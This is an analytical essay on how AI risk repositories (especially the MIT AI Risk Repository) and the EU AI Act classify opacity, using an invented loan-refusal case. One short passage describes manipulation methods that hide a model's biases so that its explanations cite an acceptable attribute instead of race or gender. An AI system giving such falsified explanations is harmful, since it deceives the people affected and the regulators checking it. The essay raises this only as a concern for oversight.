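# Is AI opacity a harm, a risk factor or a failure of oversight? How risk repositories and laws classify transparency problems

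## What is opacity, and what would it mean to call it a harm, a risk factor or a failure of oversight?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), opacity means that someone with a reason to understand an AI system, its results or its maker's conduct cannot do so. That person may be a patient whose scan a program has analysed, a manager who relies on a program to sort job applications, or an official who must decide whether a product may stay on the market. Few people dispute that opacity is a problem, but they differ, often without noticing, over what kind of problem it is. Some catalogues of AI risk list it as a harm, alongside discrimination and injury, while others list it among the causes of such harms. Laws often treat it as a failure to meet a duty to document, explain or inspect.

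How we classify opacity matters because people compensate for harms, engineer away risk factors and enforce duties, and different people do each job. The vocabulary is also inconsistent. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, reports that writers use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

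### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan to buy a delivery van. The bank runs her application through a credit model that it rents from a software company. The model is a program that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay. It returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan. When she asks why, the loan officer can see only the score. The bank's analysts can see which facts about her went into the model, but not how the model combined them. She complains to the regulator, which writes to the bank and receives the score, the list of facts and the software company's brochure.

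The refusal may have been perfectly sound. Nobody in the story is in a position to say.

Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems that classify and rank, such as credit scoring. One is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. In the loan case, the software company would know how its model weighs the facts about an applicant but refuse to say, perhaps because competitors could copy the method or applicants could game it. A court order would be enough to end this kind of opacity.

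Suppose the court makes the order and the company hands over everything. The loan officer still doesn't understand the system, because she cannot read the code. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy. It depends on the reader, so the same file may be unreadable to the applicant, difficult for the regulator and routine for an engineer. Training helps, and so does hiring someone who can already read code.

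Burrell's remaining kind of opacity comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run to be useful. Even the company's own engineers, who have every file and the necessary expertise, cannot follow how the model got from several hundred facts to one score. Court-ordered disclosure or more training would therefore not solve the problem.

A single case could easily involve all of these kinds of opacity. A regulator that gets past a company's secrecy may lack the expertise to understand the model, and the experts it hires may not understand the model either. Outsiders also have trouble telling which kind of opacity they face. A secretive company may find it convenient to say that its model is too complex to explain, and an outsider would need access to the model to check.

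Some related terms address different parts of opacity. Disclosure is the release of information about a system by its developer or user, and it counters secrecy. Interpretability is how far people can understand a model's internal workings, so it concerns complexity. The applicant asked for an explanation, which is an account of why the model produced this result in her case. An explanation can be given without making the system less opaque. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes manipulation methods that hide a model's biases from explanation techniques. The explanation then leaves out race or gender and cites a more acceptable attribute, though the model does not work that way. If the bank writes to the applicant that her employment history is too short, she cannot tell whether that reason is accurate or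 the result of such manipulation.

### What the standards mean by harm, risk and control

Risk analysts have never agreed on definitions of their basic terms. In a 1996 talk, extracted in the book chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis*, the risk researcher Stan Kaplan recalled that the then-new Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and suggested that authors each choose their own definition and state it clearly. The society later published the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, in which Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) list seven definitions of risk and call agreement on one unified set of definitions unrealistic.

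Two families of definition matter for the loan, and one comes from product safety. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write safety standards, used almost the same words a decade earlier. It is usually called Guide 51. If the legal scholar Smuha is right in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Act is essentially product safety legislation, the similarity is not a coincidence.

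The other family starts from an organisation and its objectives. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a general vocabulary, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, warns that the two approaches may lead to different strategies for managing risk, as the loan example shows. The product-safety reading is concerned with the model's effect on the applicant, while the organisational reading is concerned with its effect on the bank, which may turn away a good customer, pay a fine or get bad publicity. ISO adds that objectives relate to the needs and expectations of interested parties, so the bank can't ignore the applicant entirely, but it considers her through its own objectives.

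Definitions of harm differ more sharply, and the choice between them has more effect on how opacity is classified. Guide 51 limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. Read strictly, that excludes even a wrongful loan refusal, which damages neither the applicant's health nor her property. Aven and colleagues define harm as physical or psychological injury or damage, and define damage as "loss of something desirable". Under that definition, being refused a loan could count as harm, and so could not knowing why, since most people would want to know.

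The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but does not include harm in its list of definitions. The closest entry is "serious incident", which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The last item does not mention harm, so breaching such an obligation is enough, without proof of a separate loss. Leone de Castris reads both the Act and Guide 51 as covering interference with fundamental rights, but Guide 51's own definition of harm covers only health, property and the environment. The research project *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* starts from the resulting puzzle that the Act's formula implies risk can be quantified, while rights lend themselves to qualitative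 judgement.

ISO defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Aven and colleagues define it similarly, and reserve "hazard" for a risk source whose potential consequences are harmful. ISO's vocabulary also defines uncertainty as a deficiency of information and calls it "the root source of risk". Opacity leaves somebody short of information, so it seems to qualify as a risk source. But if every risk has its root in missing information, classifying opacity this way doesn't show how much damage it does, or whether it does more than, say, badly chosen training data. It also doesn't show who lacks the information, and the applicant's ignorance has different effects from the bank's.

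The Society for Risk Analysis glossary, Guide 51 and the Act's definitions have no entry for "risk factor". In medicine, a risk factor is a condition that makes harm from other sources more likely or more severe, as high blood pressure does for stroke. Leone de Castris uses "risk factor" and "risk source" almost interchangeably, and ISO's phrase "in combination" would let a risk factor count as a risk source. Guide 51 has a similar idea in its definition of a vulnerable consumer as one at greater risk of harm because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or "inability to access product safety information". The last item describes opacity without using the word, and it is listed because it makes a product's dangers worse for that consumer.

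A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk, according to the ISO definition reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Control* page. An accompanying note adds that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. In ordinary use the word is narrower and means a measure to prevent, detect or reduce a harm. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction measure" instead, and its examples include supervision, training and information for use.

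Writers on AI often don't define harm and risk. *Supplementary Materials (AI Risk)*, for a survey of 81 studies on what "AI risk" means, has a rule excluding texts that, for example, outline ten prominent risks of AI without discussing what it means to be a risk. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found a Microsoft taxonomy that classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing fail-safe is a missing control that has hurt nobody yet. They define harms as damage that has already happened and risks as damage still to come. In the standards, by contrast, a harm can lie in the future, and risk is a measure of how likely and how bad it would be.

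### The loan under each label

If the opacity is a harm, the applicant has lost something as soon as it turns out that nobody can tell her why the model scored her low, even if the refusal was sound. She cannot check the facts the bank relied on, contest the result or work out what to change before she applies elsewhere. This view would support giving her a right to an explanation, or to compensation if the bank cannot provide one. But the next applicant, whose loan the same model approves, knows just as little about how it scored him. Either the bank has harmed him too, which sounds odd, or the harm consists of something more than not knowing.

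If opacity is a risk factor, the harm to the applicant is a wrong refusal, not her ignorance of the reasons for it. The model may have misread her income, or marked her down for her postcode in a way that tracks race. Opacity did not cause either fault, but it made it less likely that someone would catch it and so more likely that it would affect the next applicant. This fits Guide 51's account of risk, in which the probability of harm depends partly on the possibility of avoiding or limiting it.

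If opacity is a risk factor, the response is to change the system. ISO/IEC put risk reduction in a fixed order, with safer design first, guards and protective devices next, and information for end users last, because users might not follow it. A bank following this order would simplify its model or add a second check on each refusal before it spent much effort on letters to applicants. It might even leave the model just as opaque if testing reduced errors enough. Someone who sees opacity purely as a risk factor would then have no objection left, but someone who sees it as a harm would still find the outcome unacceptable.

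Calling opacity a failure of oversight shifts attention from the model to the people responsible for checking it. Such a failure occurs when they lack the information or power to check the system, or do not use what they have. The bank fits this definition because it rented a model it could not inspect. The regulator also fits, because it either had no power to make the software company answer or had the power and sent a letter to the bank instead. The response is to place a duty on the overseer, such as requiring the bank to rent only models it can test or the regulator to demand the company's files. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* takes this approach to the Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight, treating them as controls to apply in advance and scale to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. On this view, opacity indicates that a control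 is absent or does not work. However, the label applies only where there is an overseer. If no law, contract or job description made anyone responsible for understanding the model, there is a gap in the rules, and it is hard to name the person who failed.

A harm is a loss, a risk factor is a condition that makes losses more likely or worse, and a failure of oversight is a lapse by someone whose job is to oversee the system. These answers are compatible, and one episode can involve all three. Gipiškis and colleagues place risk sources before harms in the causal chain, and add that an inadequate risk management measure may itself be a risk source. Their catalogue has entries for auditors who do not publish the risks they find, get too little cooperation from the company, or lack the capacity to test rigorously. In the loan case, the regulator's weak letter is an inadequate control. This failure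 of oversight causes harm because it leaves the misread income uncorrected, and the model refuses other people for the same bad reason. Opacity can also cause failures of oversight, because a regulator who cannot see into a model is badly placed to oversee it.

The same overlap appears in published lists of risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists 13 categories of large-scale risk and 50 contributing sources, drawn from 86 papers. It counts governance failures as risks and gaps in knowledge as sources, although in a case like the loan, the gap in knowledge is a large part of why governance fails.

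The labels overlap, but small changes to the story change which ones apply. Suppose the bank and the regulator understand the model thoroughly, but the bank chooses to tell the applicant nothing. Oversight now works and a fault would probably come to light, but she knows no more than before, so if anything is still wrong, it is a harm to her. Suppose instead that the bank tells her exactly which facts led to her refusal, but the regulator never compares refusals across the whole pool of applicants. She has her explanation, but the regulator would miss a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could see from her own letter, and finding that pattern was its job.

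## Where do AI risk repositories put transparency problems?

One refused loan can fit all three labels, but anyone cataloguing risks has to pick a heading for each item. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository as the largest collection of risks identified by researchers. The repository draws on 74 documents, each with its own way of sorting risks.

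Slattery and colleagues, who built the repository, noticed that some of those authors sorted risks by how, when or why they arise, and others by the kind of problem that results. Because neither scheme fitted inside the other, the team made two taxonomies and classified each risk in both where its description allowed. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as privacy and misinformation, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

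Transparency problems have their own subdomain, 7.4 "Lack of transparency or interpretability", within the last domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". It holds 3% of the risks, or roughly forty entries, and 22 of the 74 documents (30%) have at least one entry there. For comparison, unfair discrimination accounts for 6% of the risks and appears in 63% of the documents.

### A condition in a list of consequences

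Slattery and colleagues write that the Causal Taxonomy captures the conditions that precede a risk and that the Domain Taxonomy captures "consequent harms". If so, 7.4 seems out of place in the Domain Taxonomy. Its definition starts with a condition, "challenges in understanding or explaining the decision-making processes of AI systems", and then lists what this condition can lead to: mistrust, difficulty enforcing standards or holding people accountable for harms, and errors that nobody finds or corrects. The harms for which someone might be held accountable are evidently distinct from the opacity, and the taxonomy classifies them elsewhere.

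A longer description in the supplement sorts the effects by who lacks information about the system. Users may lose confidence in a system's results and resist adopting it, or they may misread the results and miss mistakes. Auditors may be unable to check a system for bias and accuracy, or to reproduce it. If nobody can assess compliance, a "responsibility gap" may open. Most of these effects allow other harms to occur. Mistrust is the most likely to be a harm in itself, but it isn't obvious that a person loses anything by distrusting a system that nobody can check.

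The authors also describe the Domain Taxonomy more loosely, as a catalogue of "hazards and harms", and a hazard can be a condition. The domain that includes opacity also includes lack of robustness and possession of dangerous capabilities, and a system can have either without having hurt anyone. But the taxonomy doesn't label which entries are hazards and which are harms, so a reader going down the list from discrimination to transparency sees no sign that the list has moved from one to the other. By contrast, AGORA, a dataset of AI governance documents, has separate themes for risk factors and harms, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

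The repository gives opacity its own entry only in subdomain 7.4, but its descriptions of other subdomains also mention opacity as something that makes another risk worse. Slattery and colleagues expect AI-driven "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs, to be worse than the older kind partly because they are more opaque. They worry about organisations that automate decisions, "especially in a way that is opaque and difficult to challenge". In the subdomain on systems made up of several AI agents, they list unequal information between agents among the "risk factors".

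### How transparency got its own heading

The team adapted an existing set of categories rather than deriving its own from a definition of harm. In this method, called best-fit framework synthesis, researchers try to sort their material with an existing scheme and change the scheme where the material doesn't fit. The team chose a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and colleagues, because it was among the most cited and most comprehensive in their collection.

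Weidinger's taxonomy has six areas and 20 subcategories, none of which concerns transparency. The subcategories range from hate speech and leaks of private information to the environmental cost of operating the models, and Weidinger and colleagues marked each as already observed or only anticipated. The closest to transparency is probably overreliance on systems that seem human, which is about people trusting a system too much, regardless of how much they can find out about it.

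One member of the team then coded 100 risks from the database against this list. Slattery and colleagues report that the risks that most often did not fit concerned the failures and limitations of AI systems, or weaknesses that threatened their performance or integrity. They added a seventh area for such risks, then called "AI system capability & safety", and put "Lack of transparency/interpretability" in it. In the same round they added "Governance failure" to Weidinger's area for environmental and socioeconomic harms. The two headings that best fit a regulator who cannot see into a model therefore ended up in different domains fairly accidentally, because the governance risks broadly suited an area that Weidinger already had, while the transparency risks needed a new one.

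The same author coded another 100 risks and then the remaining 577, bringing the total to 777. *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) announced the first public version, with the same number of risks, in August 2024. During the coding, the team split the entry on AI systems that pursue their own goals into two, which moved transparency from 7.3 to 7.4. In their account of these rounds, Slattery and colleagues explain each change to the list but don't discuss whether opacity is itself a harm, since their task was to find a category for every risk in the database.

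The transparency category has since kept its name and place in the taxonomy through three expansions. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 13 more frameworks added in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The taxonomy also gained a subdomain for multi-agent risks in that time. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool, released in 2026, that lets researchers pick any subdomain and see its risks beside related incidents and governance documents. Researchers who use it to find laws about opacity will be searching by a category first created for risks that did not fit Weidinger's list.

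### Mostly the machine's doing, and never deliberate

If 7.4 describes a condition, the Causal Taxonomy should show its source. Slattery and colleagues attribute 51% of the risks in 7.4 to AI systems, 20% to humans and 29% to "other", which covers risks that arise from an interaction or have no clear cause. They class 56% as unintentional, 44% as other and none as intentional. The only other subdomain with no intentional risks is AI welfare and rights, which has only a few entries.

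That zero is hard to reconcile with the team's description of 7.4. The team attributes opacity partly to the mathematical complexity of the models and the volume of training data, but also mentions that companies often treat their algorithms, data and methods as proprietary and may be reluctant to share them. This is the deliberate secrecy Burrell describes. The repository counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and a company that withholds a model's details to protect its business surely expects outsiders not to see them.

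The coding rules probably explain the gap. The team coded each risk as its source presented it, without inferring anyone's motives, and used "other" where a risk fitted more than one level. Writers on opacity tend to use phrases with no actor, such as "lack of transparency". An entry that mentions trade secrets alongside complexity fits both intentional and unintentional causes, so it goes under "other". The zero therefore reflects how people write about opacity and is not evidence that companies never hide things on purpose. Still, someone who filters the database for intentional risks will find many entries on fraud and cyberattacks but none in 7.4.

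The 51% attributed to AI systems has a similar weakness. The taxonomy reserves that level for risks caused by "a decision or action made by an AI system", but a credit model's opacity results from human decisions. Engineers chose a kind of model that nobody can easily follow, and a bank chose to rent it. The timing figures are doubtful for the same reason. The team placed 51% of these risks after deployment and only 15% before it. People often discover that they cannot understand a system once it is in use, but the choices that made it opaque came earlier.

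### The overlap with governance failure

The repository defines subdomain 6.5, "Governance failure", as inadequate regulation and oversight that cannot keep pace with AI development. It holds 4% of the risks and appears in 27% of the documents, so it is about the same size as 7.4. Much of its longer description is about opacity. Slattery and colleagues name three obstacles to good governance. One is the speed of change in AI, the only obstacle of the three that has little to do with missing information. Another is the difficulty of working out who is responsible when a system fails, which they attribute partly to "unpredictable, opaque" decision-making. The third is that technology companies know far more about their systems than regulators do, which makes it hard for regulators to write suitable rules.

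The description of 7.4 has a comparable passage on regulators, in which opacity hinders audits and leaves nobody accountable. Slattery and colleagues cite four of the same documents in their descriptions of 6.5 and 7.4. By a count of their coding, ten of the 22 documents with an entry in 7.4 also have one in 6.5.

However, the causes recorded under 7.4 and 6.5 are quite different. In 6.5 the team attribute 55% of the risks to humans and 17% to AI systems, and they place 40% before deployment, the most common timing. So a regulator's ignorance about a model will probably appear as something an AI system caused after deployment if it is filed under 7.4, and as something people caused before deployment if it is filed under 6.5.

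The loan case would also fall into several categories of the taxonomy. If the model gave the applicant a lower score because of a postcode that correlates with race, that belongs under unfair discrimination. The bank's inability to explain how the model combined the facts about her belongs in 7.4. The regulator's decision to write to the bank instead of the software company belongs in 6.5. If a paper described all three problems in one sentence, they would still be assigned to one category, because Slattery and colleagues put each risk in "the single most relevant category" even though they accept that domains overlap.

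Other people might well choose differently. Rao and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the risks in an earlier version of the repository into the seven domains, and its choices matched the human coders' 83% of the time. They concluded that many of the mismatches were not really errors, because the risks belonged in more than one domain. They tested only the domains, so agreement on the finer line between 7.4 and its neighbours is unknown.

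### What different lists call opacity

In the repository's coding, some of the 74 documents have no entry in 7.4, and several of these are lists of harms. They include Renee Shelby and colleagues' 2023 taxonomy of sociotechnical harms, whose five main types include the unfair allocation of resources and poorer service for some groups. They also include *Generating Harms*, a 2023 report by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. The repository also has no 7.4 entry for any of the three versions of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy that it includes, or for AIR 2024, in which Yi Zeng and colleagues drew risk categories from government regulations and company policies.

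The most telling absence from 7.4 is the taxonomy that grew out of AIAAIC, a public record of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) present it in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. It has nine main categories and 69 subcategories, which they tested by annotating incidents, and they meant it for the general public as much as for experts. On the second page, they say that harms are hard to identify and evaluate partly because of opacity and partly because companies have no incentive to report what goes wrong. They write that the result is an "information vacuum" that leaves most people unaware of the damage AI does. Abercrombie and colleagues therefore treat opacity as an obstacle to listing harms, and Slattery and colleagues found nothing in the list itself to put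 in 7.4.

Documents about where risks come from treat transparency differently. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a 2022 article by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, has a heading called *Degree of Transparency and Explainability*, which PromptRiskDB reproduces from the repository. The article defines transparency as the degree to which relevant people receive appropriate information about a system, and explainability as the system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Both are matters of degree, and neither definition mentions harm to people.

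PromptRiskDB's entry *Risks from models and algorithms (Risks of explainability)* comes from the 2024 governance framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee. According to TC260, the complex inner workings of deep learning lead to "unpredictable and untraceable outputs", which are hard to correct quickly or to trace for accountability if there is an anomaly. On this account, opacity causes harm when something has already gone wrong.

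Fiona Nah and colleagues, in a 2023 article on generative AI, also begin with a condition, the lack of an explanation for how a model reaches its results. According to the extract in PromptRiskDB, they then turn to the issues this raises, starting with users' difficulty interpreting the output. Kumar and Singh's 2023 study of ethical issues comes closest to describing a harm. According to the quotation in PromptRiskDB's *Transparency and explainability*, participants had a "recurring complaint" that they did not know how AI systems made judgements. But even these participants wanted transparency partly so that people could trust the outputs and hold the systems accountable.

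IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) goes into the most detail. It groups risks by where they originate: in a model's training data, in its operation (called inference), in its output, or in "non-technical" matters such as governance. Each entry describes a risk and separately states why it is a concern. About ten of the 67 entries deal with opacity in some form, spread across three of the four groups.

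The training data group includes a lack of documentation about how a developer collected and prepared the data, and uncertainty about where the data came from. The output group includes explanations that are difficult or impossible to obtain, source attributions that may be wrong, and unlabelled AI-generated content. The non-technical group includes poor documentation of the data, the model and the wider system. Missing documentation of training data therefore appears twice, as "Lack of training data transparency" in the first group and "Lack of data transparency" in the third.

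Some of these entries describe causes of others. In the entry on inaccessible training data, Bagehorn and colleagues write that without the data, explanations are more limited and more likely to be wrong. In the entry on unexplainable output, they repeat that inaccessible data limits explanations, and add that wrong explanations can lead people to trust a model too much. Too much trust has its own entry, "Over- or under-reliance", where the concern is poor decisions. One chain of events therefore spans three entries before it has an effect that a customer or patient would notice.

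For biased output, the stated concern is that bias "can harm users". For the opacity entries, it is nearly always that someone will find it harder to evaluate, fix, reuse or trust the model. The exception is the entry on unlabelled AI content, where the concern is that failing to disclose it "can result in a lack of transparency". Here the lack of transparency is itself the bad result, and the entry lists no further damage.

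IBM's online version of the atlas still separates explanation from documentation. It lists *Lack of system transparency risk for AI* under governance and *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI*, an entry about AI agents, under explainability. The MIT repository separates 6.5 from 7.4 in a similar way and has IBM entries in both.

| Taxonomy | What it collects | Entry in 7.4? | What it calls opacity |
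|---|---|---|---|
| Steimers and Schneider | Sources of risk | Yes | A "degree of transparency and explainability" |
| TC260 | Risks, for a governance framework | Yes | "Risks of explainability", one of the risks from models and algorithms |
| Bagehorn and colleagues | Risks by where they originate | Yes | About ten entries, from "Unexplainable output" to "Lack of model transparency" |
| Nah and colleagues | Challenges of generative AI | Yes | A "lack of explainability", followed by its effects |
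| Kumar and Singh | Ethical issues | Yes | "Transparency and explainability", a complaint from participants |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Harms, drawing on incidents | No | A reason why harms are hard to identify |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | Risks of language models | No | None of the 20 subcategories |
| Shelby and colleagues | Sociotechnical harms | No | Nothing coded in 7.4 |
| EPIC | Harms of generative AI | No | Nothing coded in 7.4, though it has an entry under governance failure |
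| AIR 2024 | Categories from regulations and company policies | No | Nothing coded in 7.4 |

### Does the pattern hold?

In these cases, lists of harms leave opacity out and lists of sources of risk include it, but the pattern is weaker across all 74 documents. Five have "harm" or "harms" in their titles, and none of the five has an entry in 7.4, but most of the 74 don't have one either. Five documents drawn at random would all lack an entry about 16% of the time. These five are also not really independent, since Abercrombie and colleagues drew on earlier taxonomies of harm. One of the five is about harm to animals, and the repository records only environmental damage for that document.

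Among the documents about causes, three have "sources of risk", "risk sources" or "root causes" in their titles, and all three have an entry in 7.4. Two others, about "pathways" to danger, have none. One of these is Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of how AI might become dangerous, which Slattery and colleagues used as the starting point for their Causal Taxonomy. Like Weidinger's list, it doesn't include opacity. One document about effects does have an entry in 7.4, a 2023 paper by Paes and colleagues on the social impacts of AI.

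The repository is not ideal for testing the idea, because Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that discussed sources of risk only in very abstract terms and documents that discussed the consequences of AI without naming specific risks. A difference between causes and harms would be easiest to see in those documents.

Whether a framework has an entry in 7.4 may depend more on how its material was gathered than on whether its categories are called harms or risks. Two of the frameworks added to the repository in December 2025 are based on real incidents, 499 in the study by Li and colleagues and 135 in the one by Stanley and Lettie. Neither has an entry in 7.4, and nor does AIAAIC's taxonomy. An incident normally gets into a database because something happened to somebody, such as a wrongful arrest, and nobody being able to explain the system is at most a detail. Four safety benchmarks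 and test sets for language models have no entry either. They score the text a model writes in response to a prompt, and opacity isn't a property of that text.

Documents about ethics, by contrast, are more likely to have an entry in 7.4. Five of the nine with "ethics" or "ethical" in their titles have one, nearly twice the rate for the whole set. This is probably because transparency is a standard item in lists of ethical principles. An author who turns each principle on such a list into a risk will include "lack of transparency" whether or not anyone has shown that it hurts people.

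## How do laws and standards classify transparency problems?

Unlike a risk repository, a law has to specify who must tell what to whom, and what happens if they don't. The EU AI Act does this separately for each audience. Its rules on documents and logs serve regulators and the organisations that use a system, its notices serve the public, and its right to an explanation serves people affected by a decision. The Act does not classify opacity as a harm in any of these provisions. But because it defines risk in terms of harm, each provision should make some harm less likely, and for most of them that harm can be identified.

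### Documents, logs and instructions

The most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that judges whether a person is creditworthy. Under Article 11, the provider (the company that develops the system) must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 12, the provider must build the system to log events automatically. Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (the bank, in the loan case).

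The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The type and degree of transparency required depend on what the provider and deployer need to meet their other duties. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

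The instructions must also describe the system's technical capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose model has no such capacity seems to have nothing to report. The software company in the loan case could therefore probably comply even if its own engineers cannot understand the model, as long as the bank can interpret the score well enough to use it properly. Article 13 does not entitle the applicant to any information, because it covers only what deployers must be given.

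The EU AI Act treats transparency as a control. Article 9, on risk management, lists the information required by Article 13 among the measures for dealing with risk, after safer design and safeguards against risks that design cannot remove. ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses the same order.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* also makes human oversight a control, which must aim "to prevent or minimise the risks", particularly those that persist despite the other requirements. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system, but those powers are of little help to someone who cannot tell when to use them. Opacity therefore matters under Article 14 because it disables a safeguard. For systems that identify people remotely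 from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act adds a check that does not depend on understanding the model. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 4 of the AI Act addresses the technical illiteracy Burrell describes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this article in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

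### A breach does not need a victim

Under *Chapter XII* of the Act, companies that fail in their obligations as providers or deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the cap is the lower of the two. A provider's obligations include meeting Articles 11 to 14. A company can be fined without proof that its failure caused harm.

Authorities consider damage later, when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. Where appropriate, they take into account how many people the breach affected and how much damage those people suffered. A software company with missing documentation and no wrongly refused applicants has still broken the law, but it has a decent argument for leniency.

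Anyone who answers a regulator's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The brochure the bank sent to its regulator might count as incomplete, depending on what the regulator had asked for.

### Why "transparency risk"?

The duties in the European Commission's text of *Article 50* are owed to the public. Companies that make chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine. Companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and must disclose deepfakes and AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

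People commonly call the systems covered by Article 50 "transparency risk" systems. The summary that accompanies the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) divides AI systems into four risk categories, "one of which is AI systems posing transparency risks". Neither Article 50, whose heading refers to "transparency obligations", nor the Act's list of definitions uses the phrase. The Commission names the other three categories by severity (unacceptable, high or minimal risk). The transparency category is probably named after a duty because its systems share that duty rather than a level of severity. The categories can overlap, because Article 50 leaves the high-risk rules in place. An emotion recognition system, for example, can fall under both.

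Under the Act's definition, a transparency risk would have to be a risk of some harm. The European Commission's material on AI-generated content lists misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, all of which could qualify. Each involves misleading people, which is easier when nobody has to disclose the use of AI. "Deception risk" would be a more exact name, because deception is the harm and transparency is a control that reduces it.

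The exceptions in Article 50 mostly support this reading. A publisher need not label an AI-written article if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. Readers still don't know that a machine wrote it, so the review would do nothing if that were the harm, but it helps a good deal if the harm is misinformation that nobody takes responsibility for.

The chatbot rule is harder to explain in this way. It covers honest and accurate chatbots as well as deceptive ones. The only exceptions are where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were talking to a machine, and where the law authorises the system for fighting crime. Of the rules in Article 50, this one comes closest to protecting knowledge for its own sake. A regulator enforcing either rule need not show that anyone was fooled. *Chapter XII* puts breaches of Article 50 in the €15 million band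 of fines.

The preamble to the Omnibus lists "a lack of transparency" among "specific risks inherent to AI systems", next to bias and poor accuracy. By the Act's own definition, a lack of transparency is at most a source of risk. A preamble imposes no duties, so the wording changes nobody's obligations, but it suggests that the Act's drafters use the word "risk" loosely, as risk catalogues do.

### An explanation for the person affected

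The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives the refused applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. She must also consider that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

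A person asking for an explanation under the Act has to believe that the decision harmed them, but doesn't have to prove it. An applicant whose loan the model approves is unlikely to think the decision had an adverse impact on him, so he has no right to ask about his score. The Act leaves open whether not knowing about the score is itself a harm, because it gives explanations only to people who think the decision harmed them in some other way.

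The bank must explain the decision, even though the software company built the model. It does not have to describe the model's inner workings, but it must be able to say what mattered in the decision, and its analysts cannot see how the model combined the facts. Article 86 has no exception for models that are too complex to explain, so a bank could breach the right to an explanation even if nobody made the model opaque on purpose.

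The Act's preamble is slightly narrower than the article. Recital 171, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output" of a system, but the article omits "mainly". A bank whose loan officers glance at each score before signing might try to use that word to argue that its decisions are not covered. The right also applies only where other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not already provide it.

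Enforcement of Article 86 is less certain than enforcement of the other duties, because the list of provisions in the €15 million penalty band includes Article 50 but not Article 86. EU countries must still lay down penalties for any infringement, so national rules may fill the gap. The European Union's Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, to fine the operators it supervises directly for any infringement. These are mainly companies that build a system on a general-purpose model from their own corporate group. A bank that rents a credit model from another company remains under national supervision. The European consumer organisation BEUC asks in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for EU guidelines to make explanations "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms". The Act places Article 86 in a section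 headed "Remedies", although an explanation does not by itself reverse a loan refusal.

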